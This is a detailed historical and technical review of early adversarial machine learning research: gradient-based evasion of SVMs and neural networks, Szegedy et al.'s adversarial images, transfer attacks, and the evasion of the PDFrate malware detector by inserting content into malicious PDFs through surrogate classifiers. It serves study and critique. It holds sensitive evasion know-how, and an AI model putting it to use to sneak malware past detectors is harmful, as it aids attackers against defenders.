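The sum covers n samples that the classifier labels as legitimate. In the paper's experiments, k((x − xᵢ)/h) is exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), which is close to 1 when x is near xᵢ and falls with distance. The average of these values is a kernel density estimate, a rough measure of how common legitimate samples are around x. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence extends, and λ sets how much the density counts relative to the score. Setting λ to zero gives the basic attack.

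In the toy detector, with h = 10 and λ = 20, the legitimate example pulls a sample at x = −0.5 to the right with a strength of about 1.3, while the slope of the score pushes it left with a strength of about 0.8. The sample moves right, past the peak in the score at 0, and reaches the legitimate region if the budget allows a change of at least about 3.3.

When descent on the score alone would have worked, the mimicry term leads the sample along a less direct path, which uses more of the budget. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* adds that the term can steer an attacker away from empty regions that the classifier happens to accept, which matters most when the budget is small.

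Biggio and colleagues illustrated the problem with two-dimensional data. When the classifier drew a closed boundary around the malicious samples, an attacker only had to get outside it, and plain gradient descent worked. When the boundary enclosed the legitimate samples instead, many attack samples moved far from the malicious ones without ever getting inside it. They reported that all of the attack samples evaded the classifier once they added the mimicry term to the objective.

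### The descent step by step

Biggio and colleagues minimise F with a short algorithm. It starts at the original malicious sample and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of ĝ at the current point, subtract λ times the gradient of the density estimate, and scale the result to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is more than d_max from the original sample, bring it back to the edge of the permitted region.
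4. Stop if F has stopped falling by more than a small amount ε. Otherwise, return to the first step.

As printed, the paper's algorithm stops when the new value of F minus the old one is less than ε. Any step that lowers F makes this difference negative, so the rule, read literally, would end the attack after the first such step. The authors presumably meant that the attack stops when the size of the decrease falls below ε, since their digit attack ran for 500 iterations.

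The attacker first uses the input gradient of the linear classifier, SVM or neural network under attack. This step requires nothing else from the classifier, so it can be applied to any other model with a differentiable score.

The density estimate has a gradient of the same kind as the RBF SVM's, except that it contains only legitimate samples and points towards them. With an L2 kernel, it is

−(2/(nh)) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h) (x − xᵢ).

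Dividing by nh makes this gradient small, so λ must be large to compensate. In the PDF experiment, n was at most 50, h was 10 and λ was 500, which makes λ/(nh) equal to 1 when n is 50. The paper's formula for the L1 distance, which both experiments used, is similar and still contains the factor (x − xᵢ), but the exact derivative contains only the sign of each difference. The printed formula still moves each feature in the right direction, but it gives features with large differences too much weight.

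Keyword counts also complicate the attack because they must be whole numbers. Trying every possible small change and keeping the best would take many evaluations, so the attack picks the permitted change that best matches the descent direction, usually by altering the single feature with the steepest slope. Changing a count by a whole unit may carry the sample past a minimum, so the attacker skips any change that would raise F.

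### Turning a 3 towards a 7

The first experiment used MNIST images, mainly because readers can see how the attack changes an image. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 randomly chosen images to distinguish the digit 3 from the digit 7, treating the 3s as the malicious class. They then used perfect knowledge of the model to attack a 3 that it had classified correctly.

They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels in L1 distance, with each pixel ranging from 0 (black) to 255 (white). That is enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, or to shift each of the 784 pixels by about 6 levels. Each iteration changed the image by 10 levels, so 500 iterations reached the limit.

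Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly and the SVM soon labelled the image as a 7. Even after 500 iterations, the image looked only slightly like a 7. The attack had made it unlike what the SVM classified as a 3, which was enough because the only possible labels were 3 and 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The mimicry term was unnecessary for this classifier, as the authors acknowledged.

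They called the experiment a toy example. They showed the attack on a single digit and gave no success rate over a larger set of images. More importantly, the classifier was linear, so the experiment does not test whether a curved boundary protects against a gradient attack.

The 2013 paper specifies a linear kernel for the digit classifier, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* repeats the experiment's description in 2014. Later descriptions differ. The slides by Biggio and the 2025 keynote both describe the classifier as a nonlinear SVM with an RBF kernel, and Biggio and Roli write of attacks on MNIST digits "against nonlinear learning algorithms". The two earlier texts agree in detail and are the better evidence. The 2013 paper's evidence for nonlinear classifiers comes from PDF files.

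### Malicious PDF files

For the second experiment, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious PDF files from the Contagio malware collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They split the files at random into a training set and a test set of 500 each, did this five times and averaged the results. Each feature was the number of times a particular keyword appeared in the file, a representation that three of the researchers had published the year before. Each run used about 100 keywords, and the researchers capped every count at 100 to limit the influence of unusual files.

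The attacker could only increase the counts, and Biggio and colleagues raised the limit on added keywords from 0 to 50. At each limit, they measured the share of malicious files that the classifier missed at the fixed false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. (The later slides give 1 per cent, again in conflict with the paper and the 2014 chapter.)

An attacker with perfect knowledge and no mimicry term almost always evaded linear SVMs by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Changing C, the parameter that controls how heavily an SVM penalises errors on its training data, made no difference.

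Against a linear SVM, the gradient was the same at every step, so the attack kept adding copies of whichever keyword lowered the score most per copy. It would have moved on to another keyword only when the count reached the cap. The keyword was usually /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files. Each further copy counts as much toward a legitimate classification as the first, even if no real file contains ten of them.

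SVMs with an RBF kernel resisted the attack better than linear ones, but the attack still evaded them. In one setting, with γ = 1 and C = 1, adding the mimicry term made an attack with perfect knowledge significantly more successful. Biggio and colleagues explained that plain gradient descent sometimes got stuck at points the SVM still labelled malicious, and that the mimicry term moved the attack past them by pulling it toward legitimate files. On linear SVMs, the term made the attack less successful because there were no such points to get past and it only lengthened the path.

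A curved boundary gave some protection, but far less than Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry test had suggested. An attacker who could calculate a gradient could still find the useful features despite the nonlinear transformation.

The experiment was small, however. Each test set contained about 250 benign files, so a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent corresponds to roughly one file, and a single unusual file could shift the threshold. Averaging over five splits reduces this problem, but all the splits came from the same 1,000 files. Biggio and colleagues also reported most of their results as curves, with few exact rates. The collapse of the linear SVMs after 5 to 10 changes is too large to be explained by these limitations, but the size of the RBF kernel's advantage is less certain.

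### The flat score of a neural network

Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than either kind of SVM. They had a single hidden layer, with five units in the runs shown in Biggio's slides. Plain gradient descent with perfect knowledge made little progress on most of the malicious files, even when the attacker could add 50 keywords.

Biggio and colleagues attributed the result to flat regions in the score, where the gradient is close to zero and the algorithm stops after a few iterations, and did not conclude that the networks were secure. The formula for the network's gradient supports this explanation. Its first factor, g(1 − g), is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 but about 0.001 when the output is 0.999. For a file that the network scores as almost certainly malicious, the slope can therefore be about 250 times smaller than at the boundary.

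The algorithm scales its gradient to length 1, so its steps do not get shorter on a plateau, where the slope is small. But each step there barely lowers the score, so the stopping rule ends the descent. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, suggest instead that the search probably ended in a local minimum. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the attack stops in both cases. A plateau seems more likely for files that the network classified with great confidence, because the failure began almost immediately.

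Evasion of the networks rose clearly once Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term, which showed that the networks had seemed robust because of a weakness in the earlier attack. The term moves the sample toward legitimate files even where the score is flat. This brings the sample close enough to the boundary for the score's gradient to become useful again.

The attacker could also have avoided part of the problem, without any knowledge of legitimate files, by descending on the sum that feeds the output sigmoid instead of on g. The sigmoid always increases with that sum, so any input that minimises the sum also minimises g. Descending on the sum would remove the factor g(1 − g) from the gradient, although the hidden units could still create flat regions. Biggio and colleagues did not report trying this.

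They had nevertheless avoided the mistake in the earlier PDF paper. When a nonlinear classifier resisted their first attack, they investigated why the attack had stopped and then changed it.

Severi and Oprea note that modern evasion attacks don't use the mimicry term, and suggest this may be because newer datasets are larger and cover the space of inputs more evenly. Biggio describes a simpler remedy, from a 2015 paper he co-wrote, in which the attacker starts the search at a legitimate sample. The score there is already low, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate densities.

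### Attacking through a surrogate

All the results so far are for an attacker who can see the trained model. In the limited-knowledge experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker only 100 files, a fifth of the number in the target's training set. The attacker had the target classifier label these files, then trained a surrogate classifier of the same type on those labels. For SVMs, they chose settings that penalised training errors heavily, so that the surrogate would reproduce the target's labels as closely as possible. The attacker then altered malicious files to evade the surrogate and submitted them to the target.

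The rate of transfer, in which an input made to evade one classifier also evades another, was high. Without the mimicry term, attacks built on the surrogate made the target miss only a slightly smaller share of files than attacks built with perfect knowledge of the target. Training the surrogate on the files' true labels instead of the target's outputs gave similar results, because the target had classified nearly all of the files correctly.

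This result was more serious for defenders than the attack with perfect knowledge, since keeping the trained model secret would not have protected it. The result also fits the choice of a maximum-confidence attack, because a surrogate trained on 100 files will put the boundary in a slightly different place, and a sample far past the surrogate's boundary is more likely to be past the target's as well. Later work by Biggio and others, which his slides summarise, found that how well attacks transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is and how closely its gradients align with the surrogate's.

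The test conditions favored the attacker. The surrogate used the same features and learning algorithm as the target. Its 100 files came from the test set, and therefore from the same small collection as the target's training data. A real attacker would have to gather files elsewhere, and those files might differ in ways that affect the boundary. Biggio and colleagues assumed that both sets come from the same distribution, so they did not measure how much such a difference would matter.

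Their case for the mimicry term also rested partly on the attacker's limited knowledge. A surrogate's score should be most reliable where it has seen many samples, so an attacker who stays near legitimate files can trust it more. The results were mixed. The term helped against neural networks but made attacks on linear SVMs less successful. For RBF SVMs under limited knowledge, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* reports no significant improvement. One possible reason, which the authors raised, is that an attacker who can only add keywords may be unable to imitate legitimate files properly.

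### Possible defences and untested cases

Biggio and colleagues also drew a possible defence from their analysis of empty regions. If the classifier encloses the legitimate training samples tightly and treats everything outside as suspicious, the attacker has to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must also contain a working exploit. They proposed penalising "blind spots", regions that the classifier labels legitimate although they contain hardly any data. They also suggested adding altered samples to the training set, or modelling the distribution of attacks explicitly. They tested none of these defences, and expected that better security would probably mean more false positives.

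The attack requires a classifier whose score has a gradient, which decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers don't have. Biggio and colleagues thought that a search guided by something like the mimicry term could extend the attack to these classifiers, but left this for future work.

The attack produces a list of keyword counts, but someone still has to make a file that has those counts and works as before. The authors considered this straightforward for keyword counts, though they had also warned that added content can change several features together. Other features are much harder to turn back into a real object. With the frequency of short byte sequences, for example, changing one sequence also changes those that overlap it. The authors suggested altering the real object at every step of the descent and choosing the version whose features come closest to the next point on the path.

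They also did not try the gradient attack on the detector whose apparent robustness had prompted the question. That detector, Šrndić and Laskov's SVM, used thousands of structural paths, while the new SVMs used counts of about 100 keywords. In the mimicry test, it had also learned from 20 times as many files. The gradient attack had refuted the general idea that an RBF kernel makes a classifier nearly immune to evasion, but its effectiveness against the original detector was still unknown.

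## The 2013 discovery in deep image classifiers

By their own accounts, the researchers who found the same weakness in deep networks were not trying to attack anything. Christian Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan worked at Google, Wojciech Zaremba, Joan Bruna and Rob Fergus were at New York University, and Ian Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal. They posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* online on 21 December 2013 and had revised it three times by 19 February 2014. That is why some sources, including NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*, call it a 2014 paper.

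### What the participants remember

The paper doesn't explain how the effect was discovered, so that account comes from interviews and talks given years later. In *Christian Szegedy*, an undated interview published by the training-data company Scale AI, Szegedy says he found the examples in 2011 and left them "in my drawer" for more than a year, perhaps almost two. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he says he was "too lazy" to write it.

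Zaremba then suggested a joint paper in which several researchers would each describe an odd property of neural networks. According to Szegedy, people dropped out because they thought their material wasn't interesting enough, which left a paper mostly about his examples. He said that if he had known this would happen, he would have written it alone or with Zaremba and called it "Adversarial Examples".

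The published paper fits this account. Its title refers to "properties" in general, its two halves have little to do with each other, and the half about altered images still has the heading "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". The only source for the 2011 date is Szegedy's memory. Goodfellow told a security workshop in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that his earliest written record of the work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at Montreal, but he did not publish the e-mail. Szegedy cannot have had the paper's best-known results in 2011, because they are for AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

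Goodfellow has explained in lectures what Szegedy was trying to do when he found the examples, which Szegedy doesn't say in the interview. A slide in Goodfellow (2016), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, is headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'". According to Chadha (2020), *What are adversarial examples?*, which summarises a lecture Goodfellow gave at Stanford, Szegedy had a network that classified images very well and wanted to understand how it worked. He took a picture of some object and used gradient ascent to change the pixels until the network gave it a different label.

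Pushing a picture of a ship towards "aeroplane" changed the network's label but left the picture looking almost the same. If the network had learned that aeroplanes have wings, it was reasonable to expect something like wings to appear, and the changes would have shown what the network had learned to look for. According to Chadha's notes, the natural first reaction is to suspect a bug.

These are one listener's notes on a talk, and the speaker, as far as his own lecture notes show, heard about the discovery from others. The listener's notes also date the story to 2013, two years later than Szegedy does. But nothing in the interview contradicts their account of the experiment's purpose, and the paper's references, described below, include earlier work that changed images for the same purpose.

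In the paper, Szegedy and colleagues start with the expectation that a small change to an image should not alter its label. This is equivalent to the expectation Goodfellow describes, because if no small change can alter the label, any change that does alter it must be large enough to see. The recollections describe someone who assumed this and was surprised, while the paper presents it as a hypothesis and tests it.

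Goodfellow also says that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper, where it means images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. He now prefers a broader definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the input didn't start as an ordinary image. He acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. The narrower definition applies to the 2013 experiments.

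### Looking for meaning in single units

The first half of the paper examines a different way to find out what a network has learned. Each unit in a late layer of a network produces a number for every image. Researchers had been collecting the images that gave a particular unit its highest values and looking for a common feature. If the images all showed white flowers, the unit was supposedly a white-flower detector.

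Szegedy and colleagues tested whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. If φ(x) is the list of values that a layer's units produce for image x, then the images with the highest value for unit i are those with the largest inner product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. They replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers v, which mixes the values of all the units, and picked out the top images again. These images seemed to have as much in common as those chosen using a single unit. In AlexNet, the top images for one random mixture showed dogs with brown heads. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole and that its individual units have no special status.

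The evidence is a set of images that the researchers labelled by eye. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, object that people are very good at finding themes where there are none, even in random lists of words. The slides raise the question of how much meaning people would see in equally large groups of images picked at random. Without that control, the experiment can't distinguish between a network in which every direction is meaningful and viewers who find meaning everywhere. This objection weakens the original claims about single units at least as much as it weakens the criticism of them.

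None of this affects the second half of the paper, where the evidence is the network's own label and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

### The smallest change that alters the label

The second half starts with a target. For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

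Here m is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps each value between black and white so the result is still a valid image. This is a minimum-distance attack, like the spammer's search for the fewest added words, but it uses L2 distance and targets a specific wrong label.

Since a label has no slope to follow, the paper replaces the condition on it with the loss, which falls as label l becomes more probable:

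minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The first term penalises large changes, and the constant c sets how heavily. The paper minimises the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that keeps every variable within fixed limits. The algorithm uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. Backpropagation supplies the input gradient it needs.

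A one-pixel image shows what c does. Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 0.3, the classifier outputs l for any brightness above 0.55, and the loss is log(1 + exp(1 − 4r)). The smallest r that changes the label is then just over 0.25. With c = 3, the penalty outweighs any reduction in the loss, so the best r is zero and the label stays the same. With c = 1, the best r is about 0.52, which changes the label but is about twice as large as necessary. As c rises from 1 towards 2, the best r shrinks towards 0.25. Beyond 2 the label no longer changes, so the search has to find this threshold.

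That is the largest c that still works. The paper describes a search for the "minimum" c, which would give needlessly large changes, since c multiplies the size of the change. The reported distortions are so small that the experiments presumably used the largest c and the paper misdescribed the search.

When the loss is convex, as in the one-pixel example, this procedure finds the smallest possible change. The loss of a network with hidden layers generally isn't convex, so the search can end at a change that is only locally the smallest. The distortions reported for those networks are therefore upper limits on the smallest distortion needed.

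The abstract describes the method slightly differently, as "maximizing the network's prediction error". Taken literally, this would mean moving the image away from the correct label towards whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. The procedure in the body of the paper moves the image towards one chosen label, which is usually harder. The AlexNet experiment also used a chosen label.

### Ostriches

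Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and altered them until it labelled them "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The originals they print show quite different things, and the altered versions look the same as the originals. They had to magnify the differences by a factor of ten to make them visible.

The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, so this is a typical change of less than two steps per value. The paper stresses that the printed examples were chosen at random and that no failures were left out.

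They did something similar to a much larger network that Google researchers had trained on about ten million unlabelled images from YouTube. On top of it, they trained a simple classifier to decide whether an image contained a car. When they slightly altered images of cars that the classifier had recognised, it no longer recognised them. They report that for every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

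These results are limited as measurements. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* called the AlexNet experiments "qualitative". It gave no success rate over a large set of images and no comparison with random noise on photographs. Nobody tested whether people could see the changes, which one version of the abstract describes as "imperceptible" and another as "hardly perceptible". But the main claim didn't need much more evidence. If the method failed on at least one photograph in twenty, the probability of 64 successes in a row would be less than 4 per cent. Anyone could also look at the pictures, and a network that had won the leading contest in object recognition classified all of them as ostriches.

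### Minimum distortions for digits

The detailed numbers come from six much smaller classifiers trained on MNIST. Three were linear classifiers, which computed a score for each of the ten digits directly from the pixels and used a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. They differed only in the strength, λ, of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units. The last had a softmax classifier on top of a 400-unit hidden layer trained as an autoencoder, meaning that it had learned to reconstruct its input.

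For each one, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion needed to bring its accuracy on the training images down to zero.

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, λ = 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax, λ = 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear softmax, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
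| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

For an MNIST image, a per-pixel distortion of 0.058 is an L2 distance of about 1.6 (0.058 times the square root of 784), roughly the same as turning two or three black pixels white. The largest distortion, 0.14, is equivalent to turning about 15 black pixels white.

The distortion figures for digits are much larger than the 0.0065 for AlexNet, mostly because distortion is averaged over the input values. AlexNet's input has about 150,000 colour values, almost 200 times as many as a digit image has. If the average covers all of them, the typical ostrich image is an L2 distance of about 2.5 from the original, which is farther than the altered digits of the 100-unit network are from theirs. Because the change is spread over so many values, each one hardly changes. That may be a large part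 of why the photographs made such an impression, while many of the altered digits look smudged.

The linear classifiers are the most surprising entries. The paper presents its main result as a failure of deep networks, which it contrasts with kernel methods that assume nearby inputs have similar labels. Yet a linear classifier with light weight decay needed an average distortion of 0.062, between the figures for the two networks with hidden layers, so the weakness did not require depth. A year later, a follow-up paper by Goodfellow and others explained the weakness mainly by linearity.

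Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed, but the resulting classifier misclassified one in five unaltered digits. Decay must have changed the pattern of the weights as well as their size, because dividing all the weights and constants of a linear classifier by ten leaves every boundary where it was. The digit with the highest score still has the highest score. Decay probably made the classifier rely on broad differences between digits and ignore fine details that happened to help with the training images.

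Random noise was far less harmful. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is more distortion than the attack needed for most of the classifiers. Both networks with two hidden layers still classified every image correctly. With noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial changes, their error was only 4 to 5 per cent. The authors also printed digits with noise so strong, at a standard deviation of 1, that people can hardly read them, and the classifier was still right 51 per cent of the time. (*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* give the level as 0.1, which doesn't fit the paper's other figures.)

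Geometry accounts for most of this difference. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an MNIST image a total distance of about 2.8, but that movement is spread across 784 dimensions, so the image typically moves only about 0.1 in any given direction. An adversarial change moves the image only about 1.6, but entirely in a direction that leads to the boundary. If the boundary is fairly flat, noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.6 to typically move the image that far in the same direction, which is roughly the level at which the classifier began to fail on half the images.

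A good test score doesn't show whether a classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, because test images almost never differ from training images in exactly the direction an optimiser would find.

### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and his co-authors had expected the exact form of these changes to be an accident of training. Networks start from random weights, so two networks trained on the same task end up with different weights, and a change tuned to the first should affect the second little more than noise would. They tested this by giving the images altered for each MNIST classifier to all the others.

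Many of the images also caused errors in models they were not made for. The network with layers of 100 units had made no errors on the originals, but it misclassified 20.3 per cent of the images made for the network with layers of 200 units. The linear classifier with light weight decay misclassified 38.2 per cent of them, up from 6.7 per cent. The effect was weak in other cases. The linear classifier with the heaviest decay misclassified 23.8 per cent of the same images, but it already got 21.2 per cent of ordinary training images wrong. The autoencoder misclassified only 2.7 per cent of the altered images.

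The images made for the classifier with the heaviest weight decay transferred best. Each of the two-layer networks misclassified nearly half of them. They were also the most heavily altered, with an average distortion of 0.14, so the size of the change may explain part of their success. It can't explain all of it, because random noise of twice that size caused error rates of 5 per cent or less in the same networks.

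All of these classifiers had learned from the same 60,000 images, so they might have picked up the same quirks. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the training set in half, training networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C both had two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. Each network misclassified about 2 per cent of the ordinary test images. They then altered the test images to fool each network in turn, and repeated the test with every change enlarged to a distortion of 0.1 in the same direction.

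| Test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, stretched to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered to fool C, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
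| Random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the minimum distortion, few images transferred between networks trained on different halves of the data. Images made for A gave C an error rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes raised C's error rate to 43 per cent, while random noise of the new size still had almost no effect. So A and C had learned boundaries that lay in similar directions from a given image, but not at exactly the same distance.

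The initially weak transfer is to be expected from a minimum-distance attack, which moves each image only just past the boundary of the network under attack. The maximum-confidence attack of Biggio and colleagues did not have this drawback.

Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Nearly all the transfer rates in the paper are multiples of 1/256 after rounding (6.25 per cent, for instance, is exactly 16 out of 256), which suggests that they come from samples of 256 images, although the paper refers to the whole training set. If so, the 5.9 per cent rate means the network made 15 errors, when it would have made about five anyway, and the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per cent. Sampling error of this size can't explain a jump to 43 per cent.

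"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported transfer only for MNIST, between small networks without convolutional layers. Szegedy and colleagues had no transfer results for AlexNet, though its behaviour made them think that convolutional networks "may behave similarly". The abstract is less careful. It reports that the same change can fool a network trained on different data, but does not mention that the evidence came only from MNIST. Goodfellow later credited the paper with first observing transfer, although Biggio and colleagues had published their results with surrogate classifiers three months before it appeared.

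### How much each layer can amplify a change

Near the end of the paper, Szegedy and colleagues approach the problem from the weights. If two inputs to a layer are a certain distance apart, how far apart can its outputs be? The answer is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

holds for all x and r. A layer with L = 3 can at most triple the distance between two inputs. Since each layer passes its output to the next, the constants multiply, and their product limits how much the whole network can amplify a change.

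AlexNet's units replace negative values with zero, which never moves two values farther apart. A layer's constant therefore can't be larger than the greatest factor by which its weights alone can stretch a vector, which is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives this limit for each of the eight layers. It was 2.75 for the first convolutional layer, 10 for the second, 11 for the fifth, and between 3 and 4 for the last three layers. The paper notes that a change could therefore start to grow in the first layer.

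The product of the eight limits, about 800,000, bounds how much the whole network can amplify a change to its input. A small bound would have guaranteed that no adversarial examples exist nearby, but a large one shows very little, as the paper states. A change would grow by the full amount only if the direction that each layer stretches most came out as exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, through all eight layers. Real changes are certain to grow far less.

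The bounds also do not explain why adversarial examples transfer. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* calls the explanation "not very persuasive" because a Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, while adversarial examples depend on how the network behaves close to particular images. The calculation was more useful for suggesting a defence. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* proposed penalising large bounds during training but did not try it.

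"Intriguing properties of neural networks" offered only a tentative explanation, that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability that almost never appear in a test set but lie close to practically every image in it. In a preliminary experiment, mixing newly made adversarial examples into the training data reduced a small MNIST network's test error to below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent using weight decay alone.

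### The works they cited

The paper's references show that its authors saw their result as part of deep learning research. None of the references are about security. Several are for the datasets and networks used in the paper, and others are for recent successes of deep learning in speech, vision and language.

The references closest in method are about interpretation. Erhan, one of the seven authors, had co-written a 2009 report on how to see what a unit responds to by starting from an arbitrary input and using gradient ascent to raise the unit's value. Szegedy's experiment, as Goodfellow tells it, applied much the same calculation to a photograph and a label. Another reference, from 2010, uses the input gradient to explain individual decisions of a classifier, which was also Golland's purpose in studying the hippocampus. Researchers who wanted to understand classifiers had been calculating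 input gradients for years, but they had used the gradient to explain the current label and had paid less attention to how short a step in that direction could change the label.

Some of the paper's early readers were also unaware of the security literature. The presenter at Carnegie Mellon wanted to know whether classifiers other than neural networks had the same weakness, particularly those that use kernels. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* records the suggestion that "someone should try this for a support vector machine". Biggio and colleagues had published that experiment more than a year earlier.

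## The 2014 test on a deployed PDF detector

Before the Carnegie Mellon talk in November 2014, Šrndić and Laskov, who had co-written the security paper, also tried the gradient attack on a detector that other people had built and were running. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, presented at that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes their attack on PDFrate, a public website that scored PDF files for signs of malware. To attack it, they had to overcome two limitations of the 2013 experiments, which had produced altered keyword counts but no altered files and had used an attack that worked only on classifiers with a gradient.

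### PDFrate and its thousand trees

Charles Smutz of George Mason University opened PDFrate to the public in September 2012. He had designed it to detect the malicious PDFs used in targeted attacks, and in *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012) he invited others to "leverage (and critique)" the method.

PDFrate, described in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012), ran text searches over the raw bytes of a file and turned the results into 202 features, such as the number of fonts, the number of JavaScript markers and the length of the author's name. It then classified the file with a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree was trained on a different random sample of 10,000 training files, half of them malicious. The file's score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious. In a test on 100,000 documents,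 nearly all from a university network, a cut-off at half the trees caught all 297 malicious files and wrongly flagged 243 of the 99,703 harmless ones.

A forest's score has no useful gradient because every tree applies yes-or-no tests, such as whether a file contains more than five fonts. Going from two fonts to three changes no test result, so the score stays the same, but going from five to six may change many trees' votes at once and make the score jump. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent would stop at its first step.

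Šrndić and Laskov got around this by training a surrogate classifier that does have a slope, an SVM with an RBF kernel, on PDFrate's features. They ran the attack of Biggio and colleagues, including its mimicry term, on the SVM and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate. Unlike in 2013, the surrogate and target were different types of classifier, so the attack had to transfer from a smooth score to a step-shaped one. Šrndić and Laskov expected the transfer to work because different learning methods pick up many of the same statistical patterns in the data.

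An SVM was not an obvious substitute for the forest, because with default settings Smutz and Stavrou had measured an error of 17 per cent for an SVM and 0.19 per cent for the forest. Šrndić and Laskov rescaled the features, tuned the SVM's settings and reached an accuracy of 98.7 per cent on the same collection of files.

The 2014 test compared the gradient attack with mimicry, which needs no gradient. This time the attacker copied features from harmless files, but only those they could modify in the malicious file. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one, scored the results on a local classifier and submitted only the best.

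### From a feature vector to a working file

Both attacks produce a list of desired feature values, and the attacker must still create a working file that has those values. Photographs require almost no such step because their features are their pixels.

Šrndić and Laskov left the original content alone to avoid breaking the exploit, and added text in a part of the file that PDF readers skip. A PDF reader uses the file's internal index to find content, but PDFrate scanned every byte, so the extra text changed the features without changing what happened when someone opened the file. The attacker could change 68 of the 202 features this way, 35 in either direction and 33 only upward. Smutz and Stavrou had not published descriptions of 67 features, so the attacker did not know what they were.

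The finished file usually didn't match the list of target values, because many features depend on one another and some of the targets were impossible. For one malicious file of 2,726 bytes, the gradient attack produced a target size of −426,760 bytes and a version number of −4. The target author's name had a length of zero but contained 11 characters. The target number of JavaScript markers was zero, although the original three had to stay. The finished file was 26,782 bytes long, with an 11-character author's name and all three markers. Features outside the attacker's control changed too. The position where a certain form marker first appeared, measured as a fraction of the file's length, dropped from 0.07 to 0.007 only because the file had grown.

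Šrndić and Laskov ran each attack to the end on the feature values alone, then converted the result into a file once and hoped that the file would match it closely enough. They kept the values within the range found in the files available to the attacker. Biggio and colleagues had suggested altering the real file at every step, but Šrndić and Laskov thought these features were so interdependent that the side effects of each small change would outweigh the intended effect.

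They also submitted every altered file to Wepawet, a separate malware-analysis service, and reported that none had lost its malicious function. Others reused their open-source software, Mimicus. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes a stricter version of the mimicry attack that runs all 30 candidates in a sandbox and discards any that no longer work as malware before choosing one.

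### Scores before and after

The attacker always knew how to compute 135 of the features. Šrndić and Laskov varied whether the attacker also had PDFrate's training data and knew its type of classifier, which gave four scenarios. In the scenario names, F stands for features, T for training data and C for classifier. An attacker without the training data used a substitute collection of the same size, with malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and harmless ones from Google searches.

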